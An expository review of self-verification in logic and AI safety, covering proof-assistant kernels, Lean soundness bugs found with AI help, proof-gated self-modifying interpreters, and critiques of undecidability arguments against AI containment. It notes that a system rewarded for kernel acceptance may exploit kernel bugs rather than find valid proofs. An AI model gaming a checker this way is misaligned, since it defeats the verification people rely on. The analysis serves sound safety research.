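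*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the chess-move assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The paper proves that, for an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average error tends to zero over time. The agent can still make infinitely many errors, as long as they become rare enough or small enough.

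The coordination step still needs an assumption about the agent's situation. One version requires that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another, and that one of its responses is best regardless of how it responds to other observations. The paper offers two ways to relax this. The agent can settle for policies in which its chosen response is best against every alternative response to other observations, though these may not include the best policy overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary responses infinitely often, but ever more rarely.

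Exploration requires situations that recur with stable average rewards, so it doesn't help an agent that faces a decision only once. The agent doesn't have to carry out irreversible self-modifications, because it can learn their value from the look-alikes. But if one of the ordinary responses is catastrophic, committing to try everything is unsafe.

Demski's more recent work moves away from perfecting UDT. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a model with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other.

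### The case for and against leaving proofs behind

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the solutions they give look much less suspicious. Demski also considers maximising expected value a better account of how agents behave than acting on proofs. Demski would prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties and keeps them, rather than make an agent prove that each action is safe, and would then check what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong.

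Demski still expects reasoning like FairBot's to matter for cooperation, perhaps with Payor's lemma in place of Löb's theorem. According to this lemma, if T proves □(□A → A) → A, then T proves A. Its proof needs neither the diagonal lemma nor D3.

A defender of the Löbian approach can reply that the probabilistic theorems move the difficulty into their assumptions. The UDT agent of Theorem 3 succeeds where a proof-based parent fails because the theorem assumes that the agent does not undervalue its later choice. Replacing that assumption with learning gives a guarantee only about long-run averages, whereas Fallenstein's sound theories with an unknown number of steps protect the file at every replacement, if their axioms are true. Proof-based work has also continued since *Understanding Trust*. *Working through a small tiling result* appeared two months later, in May 2025, though its solution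 is the kind that Demski finds suspicious.

The better choice depends partly on whether an agent can recover from a bad decision. If it can test a new version and go back to the old one, estimates that improve with experience may be enough. If a change is permanent, the agent can't learn from its result in time, so a long-run guarantee gives little reason to make the change.

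## Can a proof checker prove itself correct?

A proof can justify a permanent change only if the program that checked the proof made no mistake. Several groups have therefore used one proof assistant to verify another, or in some cases to verify itself. They have verified much of the code, but to show that the underlying logic is consistent, each group had to assume something that the logic cannot prove.

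### What the kernel does

A proof assistant has a large part that finds proofs and a small part, the kernel, that checks every step against a fixed list of axioms and rules. The large part includes search programs, user-written tools and, in recent years, language models. Nobody has to trust it, because if it makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof and the user loses only time.

Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes a kernel of about 400 lines, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. One of the rules derives s = u from s = t and t = u. HOL Light's programming language has a type of object called "theorem", which only the kernel can create, so other code has to call the kernel to combine theorems. Some other proof assistants write out each proof in full so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

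Trust in a kernel rests on two claims:

- The code is correct: whenever the kernel accepts a sentence, that sentence follows from the axioms by the rules.
- The logic is consistent: no contradiction follows from the axioms by the rules.

Gödel's second theorem allows a logic to prove that its kernel's code is correct, because that is only a claim that the program follows the logic's rules. Even an inconsistent logic could have a kernel that implements it perfectly. But a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that its kernel will never accept 0 = 1. Proving that requires a stronger assumption.

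### HOL Light and Candle

In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. HOL Light implements higher-order logic (HOL), the logic that Fallenstein and Kumar later used for their self-replacing operating system. Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency, Harrison proved two similar results:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom about sets proves that HOL is consistent.

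The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many basic objects. Without it, every type that HOL can describe may be finite, and a single infinite set, which ordinary HOL has, has room for all of them. With the axiom, the set must have room for the natural numbers, the sets of natural numbers, the sets of those sets, and so on, each collection larger than the one before. HOL cannot prove that a set this large exists, so Harrison's extra axiom asserts that one does. ZF proves that such a set exists, so the assumption is modest by the standards of set theory.

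The result for the weaker logic needs no extra assumption, and it covers most of the mistakes that worried Harrison. Almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved variable renaming. For example, a function might ignore its input x and return a fixed value that is also called x but has a different type. If a user makes the two types the same, the kernel has to rename one of the variables, or the function will return its input. Mistakes like this lead to a contradiction whether or not the logic has an axiom of infinity, so the proof for the weaker logic would have exposed them.

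A bug in HOL Light might have allowed a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thinks a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would be unlikely to show up in this one proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle, a proof assistant with a similar logic but very different code, which would probably not have the same bug.

Harrison's model left out the rules for introducing definitions. It represented the code as mathematical functions, and so omitted details such as whether each function terminates. He also assumed that the compiler, the operating system and the hardware worked correctly.

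Ramana Kumar and colleagues have since filled many of these gaps. They used HOL4 to add definitions to the model and to verify a kernel written in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Candle, a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, followed in 2022. Its correctness theorem covers the machine code and guarantees that every theorem the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof that the full logic is consistent assumes that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists, an assumption that HOL4 cannot prove without new axioms. Users of Candle still have to trust the hardware and HOL4, which checked the proof.

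Fallenstein and Kumar also built on Harrison's formalisation. They wanted the inner logic's theorems to be true, which consistency alone does not guarantee, so they needed the much stronger assumption that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

### MetaRocq and Lean4Lean

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use richer logics in which a proof is a kind of program. To check a proof, the kernel may have to run parts of it, for example to see whether two expressions give the same result. MetaRocq formalises Rocq's logic in Rocq and includes a verified kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) states that MetaRocq's soundness proof depends on the assumption that all such computations terminate.

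If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove the assumption that all its computations terminate, because such a proof would also prove Rocq's consistency. A proof of a contradiction would be a program, and if that program terminated, it would produce a proof of the contradiction in simplest form. One can check that no such proof exists, so termination implies consistency. MetaRocq has still been useful. Carneiro reports that it uncovered a bug in Rocq.

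Lean's developers cannot assume that evaluation always ends, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found a way to construct an expression whose evaluation never does. This does not make Lean inconsistent, but a kernel that tried to evaluate the expression completely would run forever. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean that is written in Lean, avoids this by giving up after 1,000 nested calls. Giving up can make it reject a valid proof, but not accept an invalid one. The limit is high enough for Lean4Lean to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which it does 20% to 50% more slowly than the official kernel.

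Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent assumed ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for every finite n. Lean sorts its types into an infinite series of universes, each containing the one before. Each proof uses only finitely many universes, so some finite n is enough for it, but no single n is enough for all proofs. That work concerned Lean 3, and the argument doesn't directly apply to Lean 4's new features.

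Carneiro has proved parts of Lean4Lean's code correct, but the verification isn't complete. Some of the remaining work relies on conjectures, such as that all the types of an expression are equal. Carneiro published a proof of this and later found an error in it, though the consistency argument doesn't need this result. Lean4Lean also lacks a full specification of inductive types, which are types, such as lists, defined by how their members are constructed. The announcement of a POPL talk, *Lean4Lean* (2026), describes large parts of the checker as verified and lists open problems about the logic. The project has already led to one soundness bug in Lean's kernel being found and fixed.

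### Consistency one proof at a time

In *Provability of Consistency*, Sergei Artemov (2026) denies that a consistency proof needs a stronger assumption. He accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that Con(PA) is a stronger statement than "PA is consistent". In his view, Hilbert instead wanted a consistency proof to give a method that takes any given derivation and shows that it does not end in a contradiction.

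Artemov calls such a method a *selector proof*. It consists of a program s that takes any number n and produces a proof in PA that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, together with a proof in PA that s succeeds for every n.

The idea is easiest to see in a theory stronger than PA. PA is the first stage, PA + Con(PA) is the second, and each later stage adds the consistency of the one before it. Let U be the theory that contains the axioms of all the finite stages. Any derivation in U is finite, so all its axioms come from a single stage. The consistency of that stage is an axiom of U, so U proves that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The same method works for every derivation in U.

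PA has no such axioms, so its selector s uses definitions of truth for sentences of limited complexity, the same tool that gives short proofs of the finite consistency statements. Given a derivation, s finds the complexity of its most complex formula and selects a truth definition that covers that level. It then proves that every line of the derivation is true under that definition. Since 0 = 1 is not true under it, 0 = 1 cannot be the last line.

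Artemov argues that *selector proofs* are common in mathematics. For example, every formula X is equivalent to not-not-X. PA cannot state this as a single sentence about all formulas, but a program, called a selector, can write out a proof for each X, and PA can verify that the program works. Artemov's earlier paper *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) explains why the program should be explicit. If PA proved only that a proof exists for each case, one would need a further assumption about PA to conclude that the proofs really exist. With a selector, one can run the program and look at the proof. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to ZF and many other theories, but doesn't see it as a challenge to Gödel.

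Artemov's claims met with objections as soon as he circulated them in 2019. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, pointed out that similar results were already well known. For example, ZF can prove that any finite set of its own axioms has a model. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, showed that even inconsistent theories meet the formal condition. Let T be any theory that contains Q, and let n be any number. A weak theory can prove, as follows, that T proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1":

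1. If T is consistent, n does not code such a proof, and T can confirm this by checking n.
2. If T is inconsistent, T proves every sentence, including this one.

The argument works even if T is PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. Artemov replies that a selector built this way is contrived, because it relies on the contradiction it is supposed to rule out. He accepts only selectors that come from a genuine mathematical argument, such as the one about truth. He adds that the usual view also needs this kind of judgement, because it must exclude Rosser's modified provability predicate, with which PA proves its own "consistency".

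This is a fair comparison, but it means the evidence for consistency has to come from the informal argument. That argument uses PA's induction axioms for formulas of every complexity, so it will not persuade someone who doubts those axioms, and someone who trusts all of PA can already conclude that Con(PA) is true.

Artemov's case against Con(PA) is also weak. He points out that PA has *non-standard models*, structures that satisfy its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In some of them, Con(PA) is false because one of these extra numbers counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. But every true Π1 sentence that PA cannot prove is false in some non-standard model. Suppose a program never deletes a file, but PA cannot prove this. Then in some non-standard model, the program deletes the file after an infinite number of steps. An engineer wants to know whether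 the program deletes the file after any ordinary number of steps, and it doesn't. Likewise, Con(PA) is true of the ordinary numbers exactly if PA is consistent.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that a theory T can give a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". This implication is trivial if W is T itself, but a consistent T cannot prove it if W is T with Con(T) as an extra axiom. Gadsby also gives the example of Goodstein's theorem, which has a selector proof in PA although PA cannot prove the theorem itself.

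Artemov writes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. The result lets a system certify any derivation it already has, but it does not remove the Löbian obstacle. In the registers example, the parent can prove that for every n, T proves "n does not code a proof of 3 × 5 = 12". The parent still needs the soundness schema to conclude that the child will never find such a proof.

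### Bugs in real kernels

Lean 3's kernel never had a reported soundness bug, according to Carneiro. The developers introduced some when they extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI systems found several more within weeks.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject certain definitions containing variables that had not been introduced. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, explains that only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and that such a program could already cheat in simpler ways.

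Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that nanoda, an independent checker, did too. The proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel did not properly check type parameters that a definition mentions but does not use. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that one proof can exploit different bugs in two checkers, and Kumar's proof did so. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction,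 and a fix followed within an hour of the report.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which he had found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) gives their causes:

- *A faulty memory of earlier answers.* The kernel's test for equality is right when it answers yes, but it misses some equalities. It may find that a = b and b = c without finding that a = c. To save time, the kernel stored its positive answers in a way that automatically added a = c. Its answer to the same question therefore depended on what it had tested before, and a carefully designed input could exploit the difference.
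- *A missing rejection.* The kernel sometimes could not work out whether an expression was a proposition. It should have rejected the expression, but treated it as something other than a proposition and so skipped a safeguard.
- *An overflowing counter.* Lean counts how many references there are to each object in memory, so that it knows when it can reuse the space. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an input could push the counter past its 32-bit limit. The kernel would then reuse memory that it still needed.

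The same release required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could also make Lean accept wrong results.

All of these bugs came from code, and none shows that Lean's logic is inconsistent. In the faulty memory case, the added equality was even correct. But some bugs come from the logic. Harrison mentions that early versions of HOL had a faulty rule for defining constants. The rule allowed a definition such as "c means that all objects of type A are equal", where A stands for any type. Then c is true if A has only one object, but false if A is the type of truth values, which has two, so even a kernel that implemented the rule perfectly would prove a contradiction.

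Harrison adds that the distinction isn't always clear without a precise specification of the logic. It is clear for an overflowing counter but less clear for nested inductive types, because Carneiro's formal account of Lean does not yet fully specify inductive types. Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, and Carneiro attributes these bugs to the many interacting features of Rocq's kernel. Machine Logic notes that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle too.

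Selsam's bugs require deliberately constructed input, so according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), they matter mainly to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust. AI systems can be such sources. Harrison's argument that a hidden bug is unlikely to turn up in any particular proof assumes that nobody is looking for the bug. A system that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts a proof may find a kernel bug before it finds a valid proof.

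A second checker helps if it has different bugs. Nanoda caught both attacks that an OpenAI agent built from the faulty memory, but it accepted the false proof that relied on the missing rejection. Lean4Lean probably would not have accepted that proof, but its code derives from the official kernel's, so it likely shares some implementation bugs, according to Lean's checker catalogue.

### A program that may change itself only with proof

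*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) uses Lean's kernel to control a program that modifies itself. The program is an interpreter, which runs other programs by following rules, such as how to apply a function to its inputs. In a reflective programming language, a running program can inspect and change the interpreter's rules. Researchers built such languages from the 1980s on but found it very hard to prove anything about them. Mitchell Wand showed that in one such language, two pieces of code are always interchangeable only if they are identical except for the names of their variables. Even replacing 1 + 1 with 2 can change what the program does, because another part of the program might inspect the code itself.

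Amin proposes allowing any change that comes with suitable evidence. A *proposer*, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, suggests a change and supplies the evidence. A *gate* checks the evidence and either installs the change or refuses it. In the main example, the evidence is a Lean proof that the new interpreter is a *conservative extension* of the old one, which roughly means that every program that used to produce a result still produces the same result.

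The language writes the function before its inputs, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. In (2 3 4), a number stands where the function should be, and the original interpreter has no rule for this. Suppose a proposer suggests that a number in this position should multiply its inputs. The proof has two cases:

1. If the first item is a function, the new rule does what the old one did. So (+ 1 2) still gives 3.
2. If the first item is a number, the old rule gave no result, so there is nothing to preserve. The new rule can make (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, which is 24.

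Lean's kernel accepts the proof, and the gate installs the change. If a proposer then suggested doubling every numerical result, (+ 1 2) would give 6, so the new interpreter would not be a conservative extension. If Lean is consistent, no valid proof can show otherwise, and the gate would reject the change. Since every accepted change needs a proof of conservative extension, the original programs keep their results no matter how many changes follow.

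Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because the proofs are about the interpreter, not Lean. The gate will also check any proofs the new interpreter produces later, so their correctness doesn't have to be assumed in advance. The arrangement is like a robot whose successors cannot alter the small program that blocks dangerous movements.

Amin also allows the system to change the gate's policy, the condition a change must meet. Interpreters form a tower in which each runs the one below. The policy for changes at one level is data at the level above, and the system can change it only through the gate one level further up. But all the gates rely on Lean's kernel, which stays outside the tower. The guarantee therefore depends on the kernel's code, the machine that runs it, the consistency of Lean's logic, and whether the Lean description of the interpreter matches the interpreter that actually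 runs.

Choosing the policy also takes human judgement. A programmer who typed (2 3 4) by mistake used to get an error message and now gets 24. The gate allows this change because the policy protects results but not error messages.

A system of this kind might eventually replace its kernel with a faster one. If the new kernel implements the same logic, Lean could in principle prove that the new kernel accepts only what follows from Lean's axioms and rules. Anyone who already trusts Lean's logic could then trust the new kernel to the same extent. If the new kernel implements a stronger logic, such as Lean's logic plus an axiom stating that Lean's logic is consistent, then Lean, if consistent, cannot prove that the new logic is consistent. Someone outside the system has to decide whether to trust it.

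## Does undecidability mean that no AI can be shown to be safe?

Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof that a particular AI is safe. It shows that no test can decide, for every program, what that program will do. Each proof in the previous section concerned only one program, such as a kernel or an interpreter. Several papers conclude that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI safe. Most of them apply the theorem correctly to the class of all programs, but their conclusion about a particular AI does not follow from it.

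### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) gives a well-known version of the argument. It defines an AI as containable if some control program stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. The control program must therefore predict harm, which no program can do for every program and input. The proof is the one for Rice's theorem, with harm as the property. Given a program T and an input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful action. The new program does harm if and only if T halts on I, so predicting harm in every case would solve the halting problem.

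The argument also works for a single AI, so it holds even if nobody would build most of these programs. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent AI can carry out any computation and has at least one harmful action available. If it also obeys every instruction, someone can tell it to run T on I and take the harmful action if T halts. No program can then predict, for every instruction, whether this AI will do harm.

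Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy compiled many similar results in a 2023 survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, credits the survey with noting that such results share a diagonal construction, the device behind Gödel's sentence. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that the difficulty returns whenever someone tries to avoid it, whether by using finite hardware, checking an AI again after each change, or having one AI supervise another.

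### From every program to one program

The argument proves that no single test gives the right answer about every program, or about every instruction to an AI that obeys them all. It does not prove that a given program has no safety proof. For example, suppose a motor starts at speed 0 and a program repeats these steps forever:

1. Ask an AI model for a speed.
2. If the answer is a number from 0 to 50, set the motor to that speed.
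3. Otherwise, set the motor to 0.

The motor never runs faster than 50. Its speed starts within the limit, and each round sets it either to 0 or to a number from 0 to 50, so by induction the speed is within the limit after every round. If the model never answers, the motor stays at its current speed.

The model can be any program. No general method can predict which speeds it will output, or even whether it will output one, but the proof doesn't need either prediction. The proof assumes that the model has no other way to control the motor and that the computer runs the code as written. It also covers only one kind of harm, since a speed of 30 could injure someone standing too close.

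*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. Even if this is true of the model that chooses the speeds in the motor example, the motor's top speed is still predictable.

Rice's theorem also allows a cautious test that is right whenever it approves a program. For example, the test could approve only programs that come with a ZF proof that they never do harm. The claim that a program never does harm is a Π1 sentence, so if ZF is consistent, every approved program is safe. The test must reject infinitely many safe programs, because if it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could list those exceptions by hand and so solve the halting problem.

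Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem about fixed systems is that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast for every general AI. The cautious test gives up completeness. A developer who uses it loses some useful programs but doesn't let a dangerous one through. Alfonseca and colleagues would not count the test as containment, because they require the control program to allow every harmless action.

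Alfonseca and colleagues know that engineers prove things about programs, but they consider these methods useless for superintelligence because the methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. But the motor program restricts only what the model can do to the motor, and leaves the model and what it can observe unrestricted. There may be no comparable rule for everything that people mean by harm. That would be a serious problem for developers, but it would come from the difficulty of defining harm, not from the halting problem.

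### A safe program that ZF cannot prove safe

Some individual programs are safe but cannot be proved safe in a given theory. Suppose that in each round the motor program also takes the next string in a list of all strings and checks whether it is a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. If it ever finds one, it sets the motor to 1,000. If ZF is consistent, the search never succeeds and the program is safe. ZF can prove that the program's safety is equivalent to ZF's consistency, so a proof in ZF that the program is safe would give a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no such proof exists if ZF is consistent.

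Consistency alone doesn't prevent ZF from proving that the program is *unsafe*, because a consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence. To show that ZF can prove neither that the program is safe nor that it is unsafe, _Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras_ (2018) assumes ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness.

Programs of this kind can be very small. Researchers measure them as Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. The more states a machine can be in, the larger its table. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, May 2016) presented a machine with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, that machine relied on a result for which Harvey Friedman has published no proof. Later that month, Stefan O'Rear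 built a machine with 748 states that searches directly for a contradiction, and by August 2025 Andrew J. Wade had reduced the number to 432.

Ligocki and House explain that O'Rear's and Wade's machines leave out ZF's axiom of regularity to save space. This makes no difference, because any contradiction in ZFC can be translated into one that does not use regularity or the axiom of choice. At the time of the 432-state record, Ligocki did not believe that anyone had formally verified such a machine, and thought minor bugs were possible. In October 2026 the record was broken four times in eleven days, and AI systems helped to find some of the machines and to write formal proofs about them. The smallest known machine, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states and two tape symbols, so its table has 430 entries. It comes with a formal proof in Rocq.

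A machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle must have at least six states, because mathematicians have settled the behaviour of every five-state machine by methods that ZF can formalise. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard containment would be by pointing out that nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines would ever halt. Mathematicians have since settled all of those cases, even though no method can settle the question for machines of every size.

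The 215-state machine shows that ZF cannot always settle what a program does, even when the program is short. But the developer can leave out the search for a contradiction, because it contributes nothing to controlling a motor. Someone who trusts ZF can also add Con(ZF) as an axiom and then prove the program safe in a few lines.

A more general method is to check each command before it reaches the motor and replace any speed above 50 with 0. The program with this guard is provably safe, even though it still searches for a contradiction in ZF. If the original program was safe, the guard never intervenes and the two programs behave identically. ZF still can't prove that the guard will never intervene, but a developer doesn't need that proof to show that the guarded program is safe.

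The same method works for any safe program, as long as the guard can detect a harmful action before it happens. Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, and a developer can't look through them for a suspicious branch to delete. The guard makes this inspection unnecessary for the actions it covers.

### Can behaviour be too complex to certify?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks for a limit on safety verification that comes from the amount of information in an AI's behaviour. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to a million bits, because the tosses follow no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

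Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a theory can hardly ever prove that a string is complex:

*If T is sound and has axioms that a computer can recognise, then for all sufficiently large n, T does not prove "K(x) > n" for any string x.*

Suppose T proved such statements for arbitrarily large n. We could then write a program that lists T's proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above n, and prints that string. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. This contradicts the soundness of T, which implies that no program of n bits or fewer can print the string.

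Hasan encodes an interaction with an AI as a string x that contains the input, the output and a policy, such as a minimum stopping distance for a car. Hasan shows that for large n, T never proves "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n". This is correct, because any such proof would also prove K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem rules out whatever the policy is.

Hasan then states as a corollary that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This doesn't follow, because T may be able to prove that x complies without being able to prove that x is complex. For example, if the policy is "the first symbol of the output is 0", about half of all interactions comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant interactions are common. Most of those are highly complex, but a verifier can certify every one of them by reading a single symbol.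 The same holds for any policy that a program can check by calculation. To check a stopping distance, the verifier only has to compute it from the speed and road conditions in the input, however random the rest of the input looks.

Certification does have a limit if the policy covers an unlimited future. Suppose the AI outputs a program, and the policy forbids that program from ever deleting a file. No sound verifier can certify every compliant output, because such a verifier could be used to solve the halting problem. The table of a 215-state machine is enough to describe a safe program that ZF cannot prove safe, so complexity is not the cause here either.

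Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance, which a simple program can check. This is a good idea, but it would not help if the corollary were true. Hasan defines certification as the existence of a proof in T, so an interaction that T could not certify would have no such proof.

Apostol Vassilev's work (2025) on information-theoretic limits to AI security and alignment inspired Hasan's paper. Both draw on Gödel and Chaitin. Any argument of this type has to show that a statement about what the system does is unprovable. Showing that nobody can prove how complex the system is would not be enough.

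### Machines that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the argument from Rice's theorem but point out that it concerns an *arbitrary* AI. They propose building AI systems from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems whose properties are guaranteed by how developers built them.

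Melo and colleagues also want every system to be certain to halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it carries out a fixed number of operations for each input. In principle, one could test every input of the permitted length, but there are far too many, so they suggest a filter instead. A *judge* program checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a standard output that the judge accepts. The guard on the motor works in the same way. The hard part in practice is writing a judge that captures what people want.

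The filter prevents every output that the judge would reject even if the model never halts, because a model that never halts produces no output to block. Melo and colleagues consider halting essential because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives, but halting is needed only to guarantee that the system will eventually give an acceptable answer.

A language model stops after a limited number of tokens, but an agent program that keeps calling it may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps, or a reward that shrinks the longer the system runs, so that stopping eventually becomes its best option. The counter is more reliable, because the reward works only if the system acts to maximise it.

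Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This is true only if the length of the inputs is also limited. Consider a program that takes any number n and checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. If it does, the program does something harmful and then halts. Otherwise, it just halts. The program halts on every input, but it is harmless on every input if and only if ZF is consistent. If the length of the inputs were limited, one could in principle check them all. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such checks may take far too long, and recommend designing systems for which the number of steps is manageable.

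### Every finite machine at once

Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite machines do not solve the problem. One can check a single finite machine exhaustively, but an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many finite machines, so a guarantee would have to cover them all. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no general method can provide such guarantees:

*No program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.*

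A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the connections that link them. For any program M, we can write a sentence that describes a run of M from its first step until it halts. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. A list of all the sentences that are true in every finite structure would let us recognise every program that runs forever. We can already recognise programs that halt by running them, so the list would let us solve the halting problem.

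Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every sentence, but many individual sentences have easy proofs. For example, every finite queue has someone at the end. The proof that the motor stays below 50 also works for a computer with any amount of memory. So a developer may be able to prove a particular safety property for every finite configuration.

Gumbau Mezquita's reply also leaves out most of what Melo and colleagues propose. Exhaustive checking is only one of their suggestions, and neither the filter nor the use of proven components requires it.

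Exhaustive checks run into a practical limit. Gumbau Mezquita points out that even for one finite machine, checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists expect that no fast method handles every case. But Gumbau Mezquita also notes that the result covers only the worst cases. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions, far too many to examine, yet it is easy to prove that a bishop never leaves the squares of its starting colour, because every diagonal move keeps it on that colour.

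### Systems that rewrite themselves

The other part of Gumbau Mezquita's argument concerns an AI that changes over time, where a fixed rule turns each program into its next version. The theorem assumes that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also assumes that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and that its next version does too. Under these assumptions, no program can decide, for every program, whether the rule will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

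This follows from Rice's theorem, because "keeps its safety status" is a property of what a program does. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. Lasting certification would then be possible only for systems whose behaviour had stopped changing, which Gumbau Mezquita does not count as general AI.

The paper's own example contradicts this conclusion. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule changes each program so that it can answer only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so if we know that the present version is safe, we know that the next one won't be. The question in the theorem is undecidable here only because no program can decide which programs are safe before the change.

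Under some other rules, the question is undecidable even for programs known to be safe. For instance, the next version might run the old version on a certain input and delete a file if the old version halts. But developers can choose which changes to allow, such as with Amin's gate, which lets an interpreter keep changing forever without altering the results of the original programs.

An even simpler system prints the first digit of π in its first version, the first two digits in its second, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that no version ever deletes a file. Gumbau Mezquita grants that one can avoid the theorem by allowing only certain changes, but says that this reduces the capacity for self-improvement. How much it does so depends on which changes developers can find proofs for, which the theorem does not settle.

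Testing has a more serious problem. Suppose a verifier runs each version on a finite set of inputs and approves it if all the answers are right. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs that answer those inputs correctly and all others wrongly. If the verifier adds more tests at each stage, the next version passes those too, so the verifier approves every version even though all of them are unsafe. The construction requires knowing which inputs the verifier will use, but it shows that a perfect test record can't establish safety on untested inputs.

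Gumbau Mezquita extends this result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, because none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the program's code and check a proof about it. The proof about the motor covers infinitely many rounds in a few lines.

### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, separates the undecidable question from one that a program can answer. A corrigible agent lets people shut it down, does not interfere with its off switch, and builds only sub-agents that do the same. In Nayebi's proposed design for such agents, every sub-agent inherits the same safety values. An attacker might overwrite those values, so Nayebi asks whether a verifier could check an arbitrary agent after an attack.

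With no limit on time, no procedure can decide for every agent whether it will ever misbehave. An agent can do nothing until some program P halts and then misbehave, so deciding whether it is safe would require deciding whether P halts, which no procedure can do for every P.

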